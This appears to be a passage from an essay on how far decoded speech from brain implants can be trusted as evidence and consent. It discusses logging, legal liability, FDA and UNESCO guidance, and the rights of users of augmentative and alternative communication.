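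Someone in complete locked-in syndrome can't confirm the decoded text with eye movements, and most of the other checks depend on the same brain signal. A doctor should therefore be slower to act on an irreversible request, however consistent the answers look.

### When the records count against the user

A useful record would include the brain recording, the candidate sentences with their separate scores, the software version, and who pressed which button. The version matters because a decoder that retrains in the background may not produce the same sentence from the same recording a month later. If the decoded text is a will, this record may be the only way to check whether the user meant to leave someone fifteen thousand dollars or fifty thousand.

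The same record could harm the person who made it. Chandler and colleagues describe the case of Ross Compton, an Ohio man accused of arson after a fire at his home. Police got a warrant for his pacemaker data, and a cardiologist used it to dispute his account of how he escaped. Compton argued unsuccessfully that the data should be private, and he died before a court ruled on his appeal.

A speech implant's log would reveal far more than a pacemaker's. If T15's decoder wrongly produced a damaging sentence once in 10,000, a hostile lawyer searching his 183,060 sentences would still find about 18. Most people's conversations leave no such record, so it seems fairer to save full records only for messages the user marks as important, and to let the user decide who may open them.

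A decoded threat or defamatory remark can also harm other people. The law usually holds people responsible for voluntary acts, so a sentence the user never intended should not count as a threat. Users could still be negligent if they relied on a device they knew was unreliable and harm was foreseeable. Chandler and colleagues think courts would often consider it reasonable to use an imperfect device when the person has no other way to communicate. They also suggest that a message built from many separate selections looks more deliberate than one made with a single selection. By that logic, a threat the user had checked and then chosen to have spoken aloud would be harder to disown than one from a streaming voice.

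### What regulators ask for in 2026

NSCEB reports that in September 2026 no implantable brain-computer interface was commercially available in the United States and there was no clear route to approval. China had approved its first in March. NSCEB is mainly concerned that the United States is losing its lead to China, and it lists slow regulation and the lack of a national strategy among the causes.

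The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued nonbinding guidance on implanted interfaces in May 2021. The agency recommends that developers describe every algorithm, including its inputs and where they come from, which would presumably cover a language model. But in its advice on device descriptions, software and clinical studies, the agency does not mention language models or ask how much of a sentence the model supplied.

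The guidance also recommends home testing and at least a year of follow-up. It suggests that developers enroll people who can communicate by speech or typing, and consider excluding anyone who depends on a ventilator. These criteria make decoded text easier to check, but the evidence comes mostly from people who have another way to say when the text is wrong. Developers can argue for exceptions, and at least one trial has included a ventilator-dependent participant.

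The FDA prefers validated measures of benefit, but the field has not agreed on any for communication. The FDA and the US National Institutes of Health organised a joint workshop on the problem, with a public docket opened in 2024. The FDA transcript lists a talk reviewing possible measures for people with ALS. Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues reported in *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (May 2026) that standardised methods were "not yet established". Melby works for Blackrock Neurotech, an implant maker with an interest in which measures the field adopts.

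Research on implants for movement has the same gap. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, found that 69.6% of publications reported a decoding measure such as accuracy, but only 20 publications (17.9%) reported a clinical outcome, and they used 20 different outcomes between them. An agreed measure of communication would help, but a judge could not use it to determine whether the language model had added a "not" unless the measure covered that kind of error.

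*FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices* (HospiMedica, August 2026) reported that Paradromics could connect its experimental implant to users' own laptops and phones without a new approval for each one, after an agreed testing process. Decoded words could then go straight into an email or an online form, with nobody in the room to question them.

UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance for countries' own policies. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the Recommendation's principles include freedom of thought, privacy of neural data, and transparency from everyone involved in making and using the technology. The summary does not mention language models or decoded speech, but a court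 could read transparency as a duty to disclose what the language model did.

Khajehnejad and colleagues want developers to disclose how they trained and adapted the language model and to measure how much of the output depends on it. They also recommend logs that outsiders can audit and an extra confirmation step for messages with serious consequences. They note an unresolved conflict between decoders that keep learning and medical rules that require developers to control software changes. If a sentence were disputed, a locked version of the decoder would be much easier to examine.

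Finkelstein, in *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces*, found little practical guidance on bias in the algorithms. Chile's 2021 neurorights law, for example, mentions protection from bias but does not specify how to enforce it. Finkelstein also notes that there are no large collections of text written by AAC users. A language model may therefore be least reliable for these users, whose testimony already gets the most scrutiny.

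### The cost of asking for more proof

Courts don't require witnesses who mumble to prove how often listeners mishear them. If implant users must pass a series of technical tests before anyone will listen to them, some will never be heard. Abusers also have less to fear if they know that a court will reject their victim's device. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey of 40 adults who used augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), in which 45% said they had experienced crime or abuse, most often from people they knew. The sample is small, and most respondents also had physical disabilities that may have increased their risk.

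The Arkansas court refused to treat people as incompetent merely because they communicate less effectively than others. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further by committing countries to accept augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) in official dealings and to support disabled people in exercising their legal rights. Chandler and colleagues worry that officials will reject decoded speech too quickly in the name of managing risk. For example, a hospital that required ten consistent answers might record that a patient who tired after six had expressed no wish.

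This is a strong objection to making the user responsible for every test, but it doesn't justify accepting decoded text unchecked. The false accusations made through facilitated communication harmed both the accused and the disabled people. Others can do much of the work. Developers can measure how often their systems decode a refusal as agreement, and hospitals can set up a second way for the user to answer before a crisis. Courts can allow more time and pay for an independent expert so that the user doesn't have to find one.

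How much proof is needed should also depend on the proposed action. A decoded accusation is enough reason to protect the person and start an investigation. In *Byndom*, the nurse called the police straight away, and the jury later heard medical evidence as well as the woman's testimony. A doctor should pause a painful examination as soon as the screen shows "stop", and then check whether the decoder was right. If the screen shows "go ahead" for an operation, the doctor should check before starting.
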